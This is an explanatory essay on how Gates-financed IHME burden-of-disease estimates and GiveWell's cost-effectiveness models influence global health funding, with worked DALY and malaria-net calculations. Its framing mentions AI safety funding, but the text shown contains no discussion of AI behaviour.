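# How funder-financed numbers set priorities in global health and charity, and what this implies for AI safety

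## Who paid for the numbers, and why

Donors, governments and charities that want to improve health in poor countries have to choose between diseases and between programmes, and since the 1990s many have relied on numerical estimates to do so. Two American organisations produce some of the most influential estimates. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, estimates the burden of disease, which is the total health a population loses to each disease or injury through death and illness. Most of its money comes from the Gates Foundation, the philanthropy of Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. GiveWell, a non-profit funded by many donors, estimates how much good a charity's programme does per dollar, publishes its reasoning, and uses the estimates to guide donations. Its staff recommend grants as well as rating charities.

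Both organisations set out to change where money goes. It is harder to establish whether their numbers also changed how recipients used the money. A charity whose priorities match its funder's estimates may have come to believe the estimates, may be going along with them to keep its grant, or may have held the same priorities before the funder contacted it. The question has since come up in AI safety, where one large funder, Coefficient Giving, has published its own analysis.

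### The 1993 report and one of its readers

In 1992 the World Bank, which lends to poor countries, commissioned a study of ill health for its next annual World Development Report. Christopher Murray, then at Harvard, and Alan Lopez, at the World Health Organization (WHO), carried it out with a network of more than 100 scientists. They estimated the health lost to more than 100 diseases and injuries in eight regions of the world in 1990 (Mathers 2020, *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization*). They measured this loss in a new unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), equal to one lost year of healthy life. Because the DALY counts illness as well as death, conditions that rarely kill ranked higher than they did by deaths alone. Mental disorders were among the leading causes of lost health, which surprised officials who knew only the death statistics.

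Murray and his colleagues had a political aim for the study as well as a technical one. Until then, separate programmes at the WHO had each estimated the toll of their own disease, mostly in deaths. According to *Metric partnerships* (Tichenor and Sridhar, 2020), they tended strongly to overestimate it. They had an incentive to do so, because a larger toll makes a better case for a larger budget. Murray and his colleagues wanted health problems to be measured by people who didn't campaign about them. They also wanted a unit that economists could use to compare costs and benefits.

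Bill Gates read the World Bank's report while considering what to do with his fortune. In an interview with Gibbs (2016), *Bill Gates Views Good Data as Key to Global Health*, he called it "a very important document for me". In remarks quoted by the American magazine The Nation, he said he was struck that 12 million children were dying every year and that a short list of preventable diseases, including pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria, accounted for most of the deaths. A list that short was manageable for a wealthy donor. IHME's *Tackling diarrhea* (2017) includes the episode in the institute's own history, describing an "aha" moment over the report's figure of more than two million child deaths a year from diarrhoea.

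The story is probably too neat. In *The surprise that changed our lives*, published by the airline Emirates, Bill and Melinda Gates credit a newspaper article about diarrhoea deaths, which they clipped and sent to Bill's father. In the interview with Gibbs, Gates also mentions a trip to Africa in 1993 that set him thinking. These accounts could all be true, but they are all recollections from two decades later, and IHME has an obvious interest in the version centred on its own study. The founders' later use of the numbers is better documented. *Why invest in health evidence* (Cheney, 2017) reports that, when the Gates Foundation launched in 2000, they decided early to use burden-of-disease figures to set their own priorities. They did so for years before they paid for the figures.

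### Murray's case against the WHO

By then Murray was working at the WHO. Gro Harlem Brundtland, who became Director-General in 1998, had brought him in to strengthen the evidence behind health policy. Under her, the WHO published burden estimates regularly and used them in the *World Health Report 2000* to rank its member states' health systems. Governments that scored badly complained. When Brundtland left in 2003, Murray lost his most powerful supporter and went back to Harvard.

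He went on to argue that an independent agency should do the job, for two reasons. First, the WHO departments that compile statistics on a disease also run the programmes against it, so they are in effect assessing their own work. Second, the WHO answers to its member states, some of which want their figures to look better and press it to accept bad data. The WHO replied that accountability to governments was a strength, because it consults countries before it publishes and they correct its data. It added that its constitution gives it the task.

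Mathers managed the WHO's burden estimates from 2002 to 2018, so he is a party to this dispute, and his concessions are more credible for that reason. He acknowledges that technical departments sometimes interpreted the data to produce low figures that showed achievement or high ones that attracted funding, and that he had to send figures back for revision. Member states, large and small, also sometimes pushed hard for changes, and he recalls one case in which senior management did not fully support the standard methods. But he adds that the institute in Seattle is open to similar pressure, because its independence depends on its director's willingness to resist the Gates Foundation. Murray had complained that the WHO depended on those it measured. Moving the work to a new institute would make it depend instead on a funder that had its own programmes to measure.

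Accounts differ on whose idea the institute was. The Nation writes that Gates decided to create a competitor to the WHO and lured Murray to Seattle to run it. According to Cheney, Murray travelled to Seattle to pitch the idea to the foundation, which "took a gamble", in his words. *How Academics Can Change The World* (2007), a blog post from the week of the announcement, favours Cheney's version. It says the institute was to have opened at Harvard with $115 million from the software billionaire Larry Ellison, until Ellison withdrew the pledge. A blog post is weak evidence, but if this one is right, Murray had a plan and a budget for the institute before he had Gates's support.

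The institute opened in 2007. Its stated purpose, which Tichenor and Sridhar quote from its website, was to separate measuring and evaluating health programmes from creating, running and advocating them. Gates's own purpose, as The Nation reports it, was a little different: "to make sure that everybody views this as the definitive source of information." He wanted the institute to have analytic authority, meaning that other people would accept its estimates as the basis for their decisions. An institute can measure health impartially without having that authority.

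### The grants to IHME

The Gates Foundation's *University of Washington* (2021) lists the first grant as $105,228,184 over 122 months. The university put in another $20 million, according to University of Washington Magazine's *Historic gift helps launch global health metrics institute*. Ten years later the foundation made a second grant, which the University of Washington's *Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation boosts vital work of the UW's Institute* (2017) announced as the largest private donation the university had ever received. The foundation broke that record with a third grant in August 2026.

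| Year | Amount | Term | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $105 million | about ten years | creation of the institute |
| 2017 | $279 million | about ten years, tapering off in December 2026 | the Global Burden of Disease study, tracking of health spending, forecasting |
| 2026 | $540.2 million | ten years, from January 2027 | the same three lines of work, with far more local detail |

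IHME now runs the recurring Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which grew out of the 1993 work. The University of Washington says the study will expand under the new grant from roughly 925 locations to nearly 5,000. It might then be useful to more than the ministers and foreign donors interested in national figures, because local planners could in principle use district figures to decide where to put a clinic.

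A Gates Foundation spokesperson told The Nation that the foundation had given $613 million to support IHME through late 2019, plus $210 million for a building to house the institute and other global health researchers. The $613 million covers the years in which the foundation made its 2007 and 2017 grants, so adding those grants to it would count them twice. The spokesperson did not break the sum down, but the two grants total $384 million. At least $229 million must therefore have reached IHME by other routes, so the two grants alone understate the foundation's support.

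That may also explain why IHME told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the 2026 grant keeps it at a "steady state", even though on paper the grant nearly doubles the yearly rate, from about $28 million to $54 million. GeekWire's *Gates Foundation gives $540 million to UW health institute* reports that the institute has no plans for significant hiring and that its staff shrank from 469 to 425 in a year. The most likely explanation is that the new core grant replaces several streams of foundation money, and inflation will account for some of the remaining increase. By the institute's own figure, about 60% of its budget comes from the foundation. The rest comes from US federal grants, projects with other countries and other philanthropies.

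Murray told Cheney in an interview that the foundation spends on this scale on statistics because it also uses the estimates itself, to set its internal priorities and to check whether it is making progress. Forecasts serve the second purpose. Incomes and schooling are rising in many poor countries and would reduce some diseases anyway, so the foundation wants to know how much difference its own spending has made. In *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, Abdi, Bashir and colleagues (2026) object to one donor financing the estimates, directing its grants by them and judging the results with them. Tichenor and Sridhar point out that the foundation does not publish its reasons for funding decisions, so nobody outside can say how often a burden estimate changes one.

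### GiveWell and its largest donor

GiveWell dates from the same summer as IHME. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked together at a hedge fund, founded it in 2007 because, as small donors, they wanted to know which charity does the most with a given sum. Its list of past plans and reviews, GiveWell (2025), begins with a business plan from the middle of that year. Its mission is to find outstanding giving opportunities and publish the full details of its analysis. Ultimately, it wants donors to reward effectiveness, which means it hopes charities will have a financial reason to care about its kind of evidence.

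GiveWell began by advising donors it did not know. Its position changed when it started working with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, which became by far the largest donor to follow its recommendations. The couple also wanted to give to causes that GiveWell's methods did not cover. In its annual reviews from early 2014, GiveWell separated its "traditional work" from a project called GiveWell Labs, which a year later had become the Open Philanthropy Project. Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell in June 2017. It is now called Coefficient Giving, and is the large funder of AI safety mentioned in the opening paragraphs.

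GiveWell is an evaluator that also makes grants, and despite this history it is not the research department of a billionaire's foundation. It existed for years before Good Ventures money arrived, it publishes its analysis for any donor to use or ignore, and it raises money from many people who have no connection with Moskovitz and Tuna. But because it both evaluates and makes grants, a charity that disagrees with GiveWell's estimate of its programme is disagreeing with the people who will recommend its next grant, whereas a health organisation that disputes an IHME estimate is disagreeing with a university institute, even if it knows who pays the institute. GiveWell does give every grantee a chance to review and respond to the reasoning behind its grant.

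The influence of a number is also easier to trace at GiveWell, which publishes the estimate and the grant decision together. At the Gates Foundation, the estimate is public but the reasoning behind the grant is not.

### Who writes, who orders and who pays

Analysis that guides a field can depend on a funder in three ways. It is funder-authored when the funder's own staff write it, funder-commissioned when the funder orders a particular piece of work from someone else, and funder-financed when a separate body with its own director and agenda does the work on the funder's money. The three differ in how much control the funder has over the answer. A funder can rewrite what its staff produce. When it commissions work, it chooses the question and can hire someone else next time. In theory, its only power over a separate body is the threat of not renewing the funding.

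The World Bank commissioned the original burden study for a report of its own. IHME is funder-financed, but it belongs to the university's school of medicine, has other sources of income, and, if Cheney's account is right, began when the researcher brought the idea to the donor. Even so, the arrangement has some features of a commission. According to Tichenor and Sridhar, the Gates Foundation required the institute to redo the whole burden study every year. They argue that the foundation's demand for deliverables sets IHME apart from an ordinary academic department. A funding agreement that The Nation obtained through a public records request gives the foundation approval over new hires to IHME's executive leadership team and oversight of press releases about the work it funds. A former employee, speaking anonymously, told the magazine that whole teams would stop their other work to make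 charts for Gates's presentations.

Of these facts, the foundation's power to approve senior appointments is the most serious, because it covers the people who decide on methods. The Nation does not report that the foundation ever used this power to block anyone. A yearly deadline favours methods that a computer can rerun, rather than slow collection of new data, but it does not favour any particular answer. Requests for charts take up an institute's time and reveal little about its estimates. The documents support describing the numbers as funder-financed and the institute as closely supervised.

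From a grantee's point of view, GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates are written by the funder, because the staff who build the model also recommend the grants. GiveWell also commissions some work. It has asked the economist David Roodman to examine whether treating children for intestinal worms raises what they consume as adults, and it paid two outside experts to review an analysis of water-quality programmes. To an ordinary donor, GiveWell is an independent adviser, much like a consumer magazine. The grantee's view is the relevant one here, because the question is what happened to grantees.

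### Persuasion, pressure and selection

If a funder pays for an estimate and the organisations it funds end up with matching priorities, the match could have arisen in three ways.

Persuasion means that people change course because they come to believe the number. The newspaper and the trip to Africa also influenced Gates in 1993, but he is still a clear example because nobody was paying him to agree with the World Bank.

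Pressure means that people comply, or keep quiet, to protect their funding. A UNICEF official told Manjari Mahajan, a professor of international studies at the New School in New York, that the agency was receiving millions of dollars from the Gates Foundation for its polio campaign in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The official said that publicly criticising IHME could alienate the foundation, and that UNICEF could not put the campaign at risk. The Nation quotes the remark from a study Mahajan published in 2019. The remark comes from one anonymous official describing a fear, and there is no sign that the foundation had made any threat. It is evidence of silence about the numbers but not of a change in programmes, which would be a larger effect.

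Selection means that the funder picks organisations that already agree with it. IHME is an example. The foundation already used burden estimates when Murray came to pitch, and he had been producing them since the early 1990s, so the grant greatly expanded his work without needing to change his mind. Something similar may have happened across the field. David McCoy of the United Nations University and his colleagues analysed more than 1,000 Gates Foundation grants from 1998 to 2007. He told Undark, in *The Gates Foundation's Global Reach Expands, to Mixed Reviews*, that most recipients were in rich countries and that much of what the foundation funds is technology such as vaccines, drugs and devices. If those recipients were working on vaccines anyway, the foundation changed the make-up of global health without changing any organisation's plans. McCoy's description is consistent with this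 but cannot confirm it, because it does not cover what the recipients were doing before.

That missing information would distinguish selection from the other possibilities. If an organisation's budget and strategy were the same before its first grant as after, the funder selected it. Any shift in the field will then come from which organisations grew, rather than from changes in what each of them did.

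When an organisation did change its priorities, the best way to tell whether it was persuaded by the number or pressured by the funder is to look at what happens without the funder's money. People who were persuaded should say the same thing in private as in public, and should keep to their new priorities after the grant ends. If the number is convincing on its merits, organisations that never took the money should change too. *Strengthening accountability of the global health metrics enterprise* (Shiffman and Shawar, 2020) lists England and China among the countries where the GBD has shaped policy, and England at least did not need a Gates grant. But the list comes from an article by Murray and Lopez, who were describing the influence of their own work. People who were pressured say one thing in public and another in private. Abdi and colleagues describe this in poor and conflict-affected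 countries, where ministries open their funding proposals with external burden estimates that their own statisticians privately doubt. They offer no survey or interviews to support the claim, so for now it only suggests what to look for.

Timing is weak evidence that a funder changed an organisation's priorities. An organisation that changes direction in the month its grant arrives may have been persuaded years earlier and had no money to act. The number may also have had no influence, because funder and grantee both read the same new trial and drew the same conclusion. Revisions to the estimates help with that problem, because an estimate can change without any new trial. Mathers describes how IHME's figure for worldwide deaths from opioid dependence rose from 86,200 in one edition of the GBD to 109,500 in the next, because the institute had left out deaths from prescription opioids and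 then put them back. The actual number of deaths had not changed by a comparable amount, so if spending follows a revision like this, it is responding to the estimate.

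## How a burden-of-disease estimate is made

A burden estimate is only partly a count. Much of it comes from modelling and from several judgements about how bad different kinds of ill health are. This is why IHME could raise its figure for opioid deaths by about a quarter without a matching rise in actual deaths. The current version is GBD 2023, which IHME and more than 14,000 collaborators published in October 2025 as *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*. IHME researchers were still using it in July 2026, in *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap* (Hay, Nam and colleagues, 2026). GBD 2023 puts the world's loss of health in 2023 at 2.80 billion DALYs. The Gates Foundation and Bloomberg Philanthropies paid for it and, according to the GBD 2023 paper, had no role in its design, analysis or writing.

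### From deaths and cases to DALYs

IHME adds up two quantities, years of life lost (YLL) and years lived with disability (YLD):

- YLL = deaths × standard life expectancy remaining at the age of death
- YLD = people living with the condition × disability weight
- DALYs = YLL + YLD

The calculation starts with the number of deaths from each cause, and *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* gives the current list of causes. Death certificates are the best source, but even good ones need editing, because doctors often record something that can't be the underlying cause, such as senility or heart failure. Statisticians call these entries garbage codes, and IHME's algorithms reassign them to the most probable underlying cause. Even in the United States, which has excellent records, 12.6% of deaths are reassigned this way, according to *Chronic Disease and Disability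 in the United States*. The share ranges from 8.4% in South Dakota to 21.3% in Alabama.

Next, IHME multiplies the deaths at each age by the years a person of that age would have left under a standard life table. The published method uses the same standard for everyone, so the death of a 30-year-old counts for as much in Chad as in Japan. Tichenor and Sridhar describe the standard differently, as each population's own healthy life expectancy.

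For illness, the traditional method multiplies the number of new cases by their average duration and by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people in a year, each with 60 years remaining under the standard table, and makes 100,000 people ill for half a year each, at a weight of 0.1. The deaths account for 1,000 × 60 = 60,000 years of life lost and the illness for 100,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5,000 years lived with disability, so the disease's burden is 65,000 DALYs.

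Since GBD 2010, IHME has counted the people who are ill at a given time instead of new cases. Both methods give the same result for a short illness that strikes at a steady rate. In the example, about 50,000 people are ill on an average day, and 50,000 × 0.1 is again 5,000. For long illnesses, the methods assign the burden to different years. If a woman loses her sight at 20, the older method counts all her future years of blindness in that year, while the current one counts one year of blindness for each year she lives with it. IHME still counts deaths the older way, assigning all 60 lost years to the year of death, so a DALY total for 2023 includes future years lost to death but not future years of disability.

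IHME also adjusts for people who have more than one condition. Somebody with two conditions weighted 0.1 and 0.2 keeps 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of full health, so the loss is 0.28 rather than the 0.3 given by adding the weights. This stops a person with many conditions from losing more than one year of health per year.

Years of life lost make up about 65% of the world's DALYs and years lived with disability about 35%. Ischaemic heart disease is the largest cause, at 193 million DALYs, followed by disorders of newborn babies at 170 million and stroke at 157 million. These figures measure how much health each disease takes away, not how much health a dollar spent on it would restore.

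### Where nobody registers the deaths

Murray told the online magazine Think Global Health that about 100 countries register all or nearly all deaths and their causes. Elsewhere IHME has to infer the causes from other evidence, such as verbal autopsies, in which an interviewer asks relatives about the symptoms before a death and a doctor or a computer assigns a likely cause. Murray called such methods "much less robust". He also said that registration had made no real progress in sub-Saharan Africa, where foreign donors most often use the estimates, so the evidence there is unlikely to improve soon.

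The study has become far more detailed. The first edition covered eight regions and five age groups, according to Bhutta's (2025) editorial *Global Burden of Disease 2023*. The current one gives figures for 375 diseases and injuries in 204 countries and territories, for both sexes, 25 age groups and every year since 1990. That comes to as many as 130 million combinations, not counting 660 places below the national level. IHME has about 120,000 sources on diseases and injuries, and a great many combinations have no measurement of their own, so IHME has to model them. The share it models can't be worked out from these totals, because a single survey may cover many ages and conditions, and one source can therefore supply data for thousands of combinations.

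IHME fills gaps in the data by imputation, which means using a modelled value where a measurement is missing. One kind of imputation uses data from comparable places, usually countries in the same region with similar incomes. Tichenor and Sridhar give the example of malaria in the Central African Republic, where civil war has left disease surveillance incomplete since 2012 but IHME still publishes an estimate. Another kind uses related indicators. For malaria, these include maps estimating how common the parasite is in each area. For many other conditions, the model can use income, schooling or access to health care.

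According to *Burden of non-communicable diseases among adolescents and young adults aged 10–24 years*, IHME's cause-of-death model tries many combinations of methods and indicators, tests how well each predicts data it was not fitted to, and then combines them based on their performance. This is a sensible safeguard against modellers favouring their own theories, but the test can only be run where there are data to predict. A combination that does well in countries with good records might do badly in the Central African Republic, and nobody could detect the error without counting deaths there.

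Imputation also makes it harder to see whether a health programme worked. Suppose a model predicts child deaths in a district from income and schooling, and a charity then halves those deaths without changing either. The estimate will not change until somebody collects new data. If the modellers add the programme's coverage as an indicator, the estimate will fall, but only because the model already assumes that coverage saves lives. A funder that wants to check its own progress, as the Gates Foundation does, needs to know which figures were measured.

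Estimates are most uncertain for places with the weakest health systems, because these places lack clinics and registry offices that would produce the data. To show the uncertainty, IHME generates 250 plausible versions of each estimate and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of them. For the 2023 world total, the range is 2.57 to 3.08 billion DALYs. Nearly all of that spread comes from years lived with disability, which range from 756 million to 1.28 billion. The range for years of life lost is only 1.78 to 1.84 billion.

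The range for deaths is narrow, but the figures for each disease, which donors use to choose between diseases, are often much less certain. If IHME attributes a child's death to malaria when the cause was pneumonia, the figures for both diseases are wrong, but the world total stays the same because the child lost the same number of years. IHME estimates that malaria's burden, adjusted for population size and age, fell by 21.4% between 2010 and 2023, but the range runs from 5.4% to 45.4%, so progress could have been disappointing or very good. Abdi and colleagues complain that estimates routinely reach policymakers without such ranges.

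IHME defends imputation on the grounds that people tend to read a missing figure as "an estimate of no problem", a phrase Tichenor and Sridhar quote from Murray and Lopez. Murray's example is mental illness, which in 1990 had few advocates and no global figures, and which officials found easy to ignore. The defence is partly persuasive. A rough estimate with a range that reflects its uncertainty is better than no figure, because a health minister without one will still set a budget for depression, and that budget may well be zero.

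World Bank staff took a different view of the consequences in 2018, when they decided against using IHME's estimates in an index of countries' health and education. They told an audience in Washington that if they filled the gaps, they would lose a platform for arguing that countries should collect better data, and ministers would find it hard to trace an imputed number back to anything in their own country. In Think Global Health's *around the world chronic diseases are rising*, the epidemiologist Prabhat Jha calls a new GBD round's estimates of global risk factors and trends "not reliable" because they come from complex models built on sparse data. IHME's argument justifies publishing a rough figure for a neglected disease. It is a much weaker reason to publish a figure for each year and each district, because readers who have a national figure would not mistake a missing district figure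 for a claim that the district is healthy.

### The value judgements

Somebody has to decide how many years of deafness are as bad as one year of being dead, and the disability weights record that decision. Better data would not settle this part of the estimate, because no survey of patients can reveal the answer.

According to Abdi and colleagues, a panel of health professionals, mostly from rich countries, set the weights for the original study. They assessed 22 conditions using the person trade-off, judging how many people with one condition you would have to help to do as much good as helping a given number with another. They then weighted the remaining conditions by analogy with those 22. Critics objected that people in poor countries, who had most of the diseases, had no say in the weights. For GBD 2010, IHME replaced the panel's weights with new ones from surveys in which members of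 the general public, including some in poorer countries, compared descriptions of hypothetical states of health.

The change answered part of the objection. Members of the public are more representative than a panel of doctors, but most of them have never had the condition they are judging. The surveys also produced a single set of weights for the whole world. Abdi and colleagues cite a household survey in Cape Town whose respondents gave significantly different weights from the global set. They also cite a study of hospital treatments in India in which the choice of weights substantially changed the estimated benefit and, as a result, how the treatments ranked on cost-effectiveness. These two studies show that the choice of weights can change a decision, though they don't show that the global weights are wrong on average.

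In the worked example, doubling the disability weight from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the years lived with disability from 5,000 to 10,000. This increases the total burden by about 8%, from 65,000 to 70,000. The effect is small because most of this disease's burden comes from deaths. If a condition never kills, doubling its weight doubles its whole burden.

Low back pain shows how much this can affect a ranking. It is the world's largest cause of years lived with disability, with 70.4 million in 2023, ahead of depressive disorders at 56.0 million and anxiety disorders at 55.4 million. If its disability weights were a quarter lower, its burden would be about 52.8 million and it would drop from first place to fifth, also behind falls and hearing loss. Such a revision is plausible. Mathers lists low back pain among seven conditions or groups of conditions for which the WHO has used its own weights in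 place of IHME's. The others are infertility, intellectual disability, vision loss, hearing loss, dementia and drug use disorders.

The weights also depend on how severe each case is, so mild depression has a lower weight than severe depression. For most conditions that are split this way, IHME takes the share of cases at each level of severity largely from a few surveys in Australia and the United States. It acknowledges that this could bias the results where people have less access to treatment. If untreated cases tend to be worse, the estimates will understate the burden of depression in poor countries, whereas the study's founders set out to correct exaggeration. In the next round, IHME plans to adjust severity for access to care for several conditions.

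Researchers have since dropped two other judgements. The original DALY gave less weight to years lived in childhood and old age than to years in between, so a year of a 25-year-old's life counted for more than a year of a 70-year-old's. It also discounted the future at 3% a year, so a year of life 23 years away counted about half as much as the coming one. Tichenor and Sridhar date the end of age weighting to 1997, while Mathers says that both practices ended with GBD 2010. Mathers is more likely to be right, since he ran the WHO's estimates for most of the years in between. Every year of healthy life now counts the same, whoever lives it and whenever it falls, which is also a value judgement.

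The remaining choice is the reference life expectancy. The WHO, which published its own estimates for 2000–2023 on 2 October 2026 (WHO 2026), has used a table with a life expectancy at birth of 92 years. According to Mathers, this is a projection of the highest life expectancy any population will reach by 2050. No country has a life expectancy that high now. Under this table, almost every death counts as premature. Increasing the reference life expectancy raises the estimated burden of diseases of old age by the largest proportion. Two extra years add about 2% to the loss from a newborn's death, but 20% to the loss from the death of someone with ten years remaining.

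The table below applies each choice separately to the worked example. Changing the reference moves the total by several thousand DALYs, and bringing back the old 3% discount would halve it.

| Choice | Years of life lost | Years lived with disability | Total DALYs | Share from illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first calculated | 60,000 | 5,000 | 65,000 | 8% |
| Disability weight of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 | 14% |
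| 54 years remaining instead of 60 | 54,000 | 5,000 | 59,000 | 8% |
| Future years discounted at 3% | about 28,000 | about 5,000 | about 33,000 | 15% |

### Why the past keeps changing

Each new round of the GBD replaces the whole series, back to 1990. Surveys arrive late, so researchers learn more about 2010 long after 2010, and their methods improve. If IHME added only the newest year, the difference between that year and the one before would mix real changes in health with changes in method. Re-estimating all the years together keeps the estimates within each edition consistent.

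The drawback is that figures from different editions are no longer comparable. For GBD 2016, for example, IHME made its own estimates of births for the first time and put China's at 11.3 million for the year, while the United Nations' figure was 16.8 million. At the same infant death rate, a third fewer births means a third fewer infant deaths. Mathers reports that IHME's estimate of deaths among children under five therefore dropped substantially from the previous edition. Someone comparing the two editions would have seen a large improvement in child survival, but much of it came from the revised number of children.

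World Bank staff gave this as another reason for not using IHME's estimates in their index, since they wanted to track countries' progress from year to year. A reader comparing two years can avoid the worst of the problem by taking both figures from the same edition, so that the method doesn't change between them. The trend will still depend on the model that produced it.

The increase in mental illness is an example. In GBD 2023, the burden of anxiety disorders, adjusted for population size and age, rose by 62.8% between 2010 and 2023, more than that of any other leading cause. Depressive disorders rose by 26.3%. Anxiety disorders and major depression are also two of only four conditions for which IHME switched to a new model in this round, because the old one could flatten trends where data were sparse. Much of the increase may be real, particularly after the pandemic, and the new model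 may well be better at finding it. But *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries* itself warns that such trends can reflect changes in how often doctors detect and report a condition.

Better record-keeping can also make deaths appear to rise. Murray said in the interview with Think Global Health that several Indian states are registering a growing share of their deaths, but not yet enough for IHME to tell confidently whether more people are dying or more deaths are being recorded.

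Comparing editions is useful for finding revisions like the one to opioid deaths, even though it can mislead a health minister. The number of people who died in 2010 is fixed, so if two editions give different figures for that year, the difference must come from new data or a new method.

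## How GiveWell's model ranks programmes

GiveWell judges programmes by cost-effectiveness, meaning how much good another dollar would do, rather than by the burden of the disease they target. Treating a disease that takes away millions of years of healthy life may still be a poor use of the next donation, because treatment is expensive or because other donors already fund it where it would do the most good.

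Treatment for acute malnutrition, for example, can save lives, but many treatment programmes fall below GiveWell's funding threshold, according to Opportunities for Youth's *How GiveWell Is Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026). GiveWell is looking for cheaper ways to provide treatment.

GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — Support for ITN Campaigns in Chad, DRC, Nigeria* explains a December 2024 grant of $96 million for mosquito nets against malaria, estimated to do about 14 times as much good as giving the same money away in cash. GiveWell's threshold was then eight times. Staff roughly estimated that the average programme of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which works on three of the world's deadliest infectious diseases, did five times as much good as cash.

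The value of a donation also depends on how much money the charity has already received. GiveWell (2021) illustrates this with invented figures for the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that buys nets. Suppose AMF can spend $1 million where malaria is worst and save 200 lives, at $5,000 each. It can then spend another $2 million in places with less malaria and save 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average for the whole $3 million is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000. Real costs vary about as much. For two March 2024 grants for the same malaria medicine, GiveWell estimated a cost per life saved of about $3,500 in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. Because costs vary this much, it runs its model separately for each programme in each country or province.

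### Nets in Ituri, step by step

In August 2025 GiveWell recommended $9.6 million for AMF to distribute 4.4 million insecticide-treated nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). GiveWell (2026) published the main figures the following July. An earlier grant had paid for the nets, but the model uses the full cost of buying and delivering nets, whichever part a grant covers. The 400,000 children in the table are therefore this grant's share of the children the campaign reaches.

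| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Children under five reached | $9.6 million ÷ $24 | 400,000 |
| Those who would not have slept under a net anyway | 400,000 × 76% | about 304,000 |
| Years of protection | 304,000 × 1.5 | about 456,000 |
| Malaria deaths in those years without nets | 456,000 × 1.11% | about 5,060 |
| Deaths averted | 5,060 × 50% | about 2,530 |
| Cost per death averted | $9.6 million ÷ 2,530 | about $3,800 |
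| Value, at a moral weight of 116 per death | 2,530 × 116 | about 293,000 units |
| Value per dollar | 293,000 ÷ $9.6 million | about 0.031 units |
| Multiple of the cash benchmark | 0.031 ÷ 0.0034 | about 9 |
| With older people's deaths and later income | 9 ÷ 63% | about 14 |
| With the remaining adjustments | 14.3 × 1.53 × 0.75 × 0.99 × 0.96 | about 16 |

The weight of 116 comes from GiveWell's December 2024 model for nets. GiveWell gives the benchmark only as "approximately 0.003" units per dollar, and 0.0034 is the value that reproduces its published results.

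The cost per child is $24, although a net costs only about $5 to buy and deliver, because most of the people under the nets are older than five and some nets go unused. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) gives the figures for Uganda. A net cost $4.25, people used 63% of the nets, 1.8 people slept under each, and 17% of the population was under five. Dividing $4.25 by 0.63 × 1.8 × 0.17 gives about $22 per child. For Ituri, GiveWell lowered its estimate of net use by 15%, to 62%, after another organisation's analysis of surveys suggested that people there used nets less than people elsewhere in the country.

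GiveWell's model uses IHME's work to estimate the death rate. GiveWell used to rely almost exclusively on the GBD for this, until staff reviewing their own work found that other sources sometimes differed from it substantially. They began to combine it with estimates from a United Nations group and with household surveys, which raised the malaria death rate by 72% in Chad and 10% in the DRC. They then added 26% for Ituri, because the province appears to have more malaria than the DRC as a whole. The model also counts children who die of something else after malaria has weakened them.

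GiveWell acknowledges that it doesn't "deeply understand why these sources differ". For each input, staff give a range that they think is 50% likely to contain the true value. The range for Ituri's death rate is 0.44% to 1.8% a year, and varying that rate alone would put the campaign anywhere from 6 to 25 times the benchmark. No other input in the published summary changes the result as much. Weak burden estimates in places where few deaths are registered therefore make the estimate for nets uncertain too.

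The evidence that nets work is much better. A review of randomised trials found that distributing nets reduced malaria cases by 45%. GiveWell estimates that full, effective coverage would reduce young children's malaria deaths by 68%. This figure is presumably higher because some people in the trials didn't use their nets. GiveWell then lowers its estimate to 50% for Ituri, partly because mosquitoes are becoming more resistant to the insecticide.

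*The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes how GiveWell has since checked the effect in the DRC by comparing nearby households on opposite sides of provincial borders, where one province had recently distributed nets and the other had not. GiveWell found that recent campaigns reduced both malaria infections and child deaths. This supports the model, although GiveWell was checking its own estimate and was still reviewing the results of an independent replication. It also found that nets wear out quickly. More than 80% of babies slept under one just after a campaign and about 50% did two years later, and GiveWell predicted that about 20% would after three years.

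About a fifth of the benefit in Ituri comes from higher incomes later in life, for which the evidence is much weaker. Two studies found that past efforts to eradicate malaria in the Americas and India raised incomes in the long run. In 2023 GiveWell discounted the studies' combined result by 70% because it doubted the quality of the evidence. In its December 2024 model, GiveWell assumes that each childhood case averted raises adult income by 0.6% for 40 years. In the 2023 model this benefit was worth 0.23 units per case, so preventing about 500 cases counted as much as preventing one young child's death.

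GiveWell then adds 53% for benefits and downsides that the main calculation leaves out. Without this addition, the final multiple for Ituri would be about 10 instead of 16. GiveWell also deducts 25% for factors specific to the grantee, compared with 4% for AMF's campaigns in Nigeria. Ituri is insecure, so fewer people can monitor a distribution in person and more nets may go missing.

The last two adjustments account for the grant's effect on other funders' spending. The model deducts 1% because the campaign may draw spending by governments or other donors away from other uses. It also deducts for funging, GiveWell's term for when its grant frees money that another donor would have spent on the campaign. GiveWell put the chance of this at only 5% in Ituri, because cuts in American aid had left the Global Fund short of money. The deduction is smaller than 5% because the freed money would still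 do some good. If that money achieved 5 times the benchmark instead of 16, the expected loss would be 5% × (16 − 5) ÷ 16, or about 3.4%. GiveWell's published deduction is 4%.

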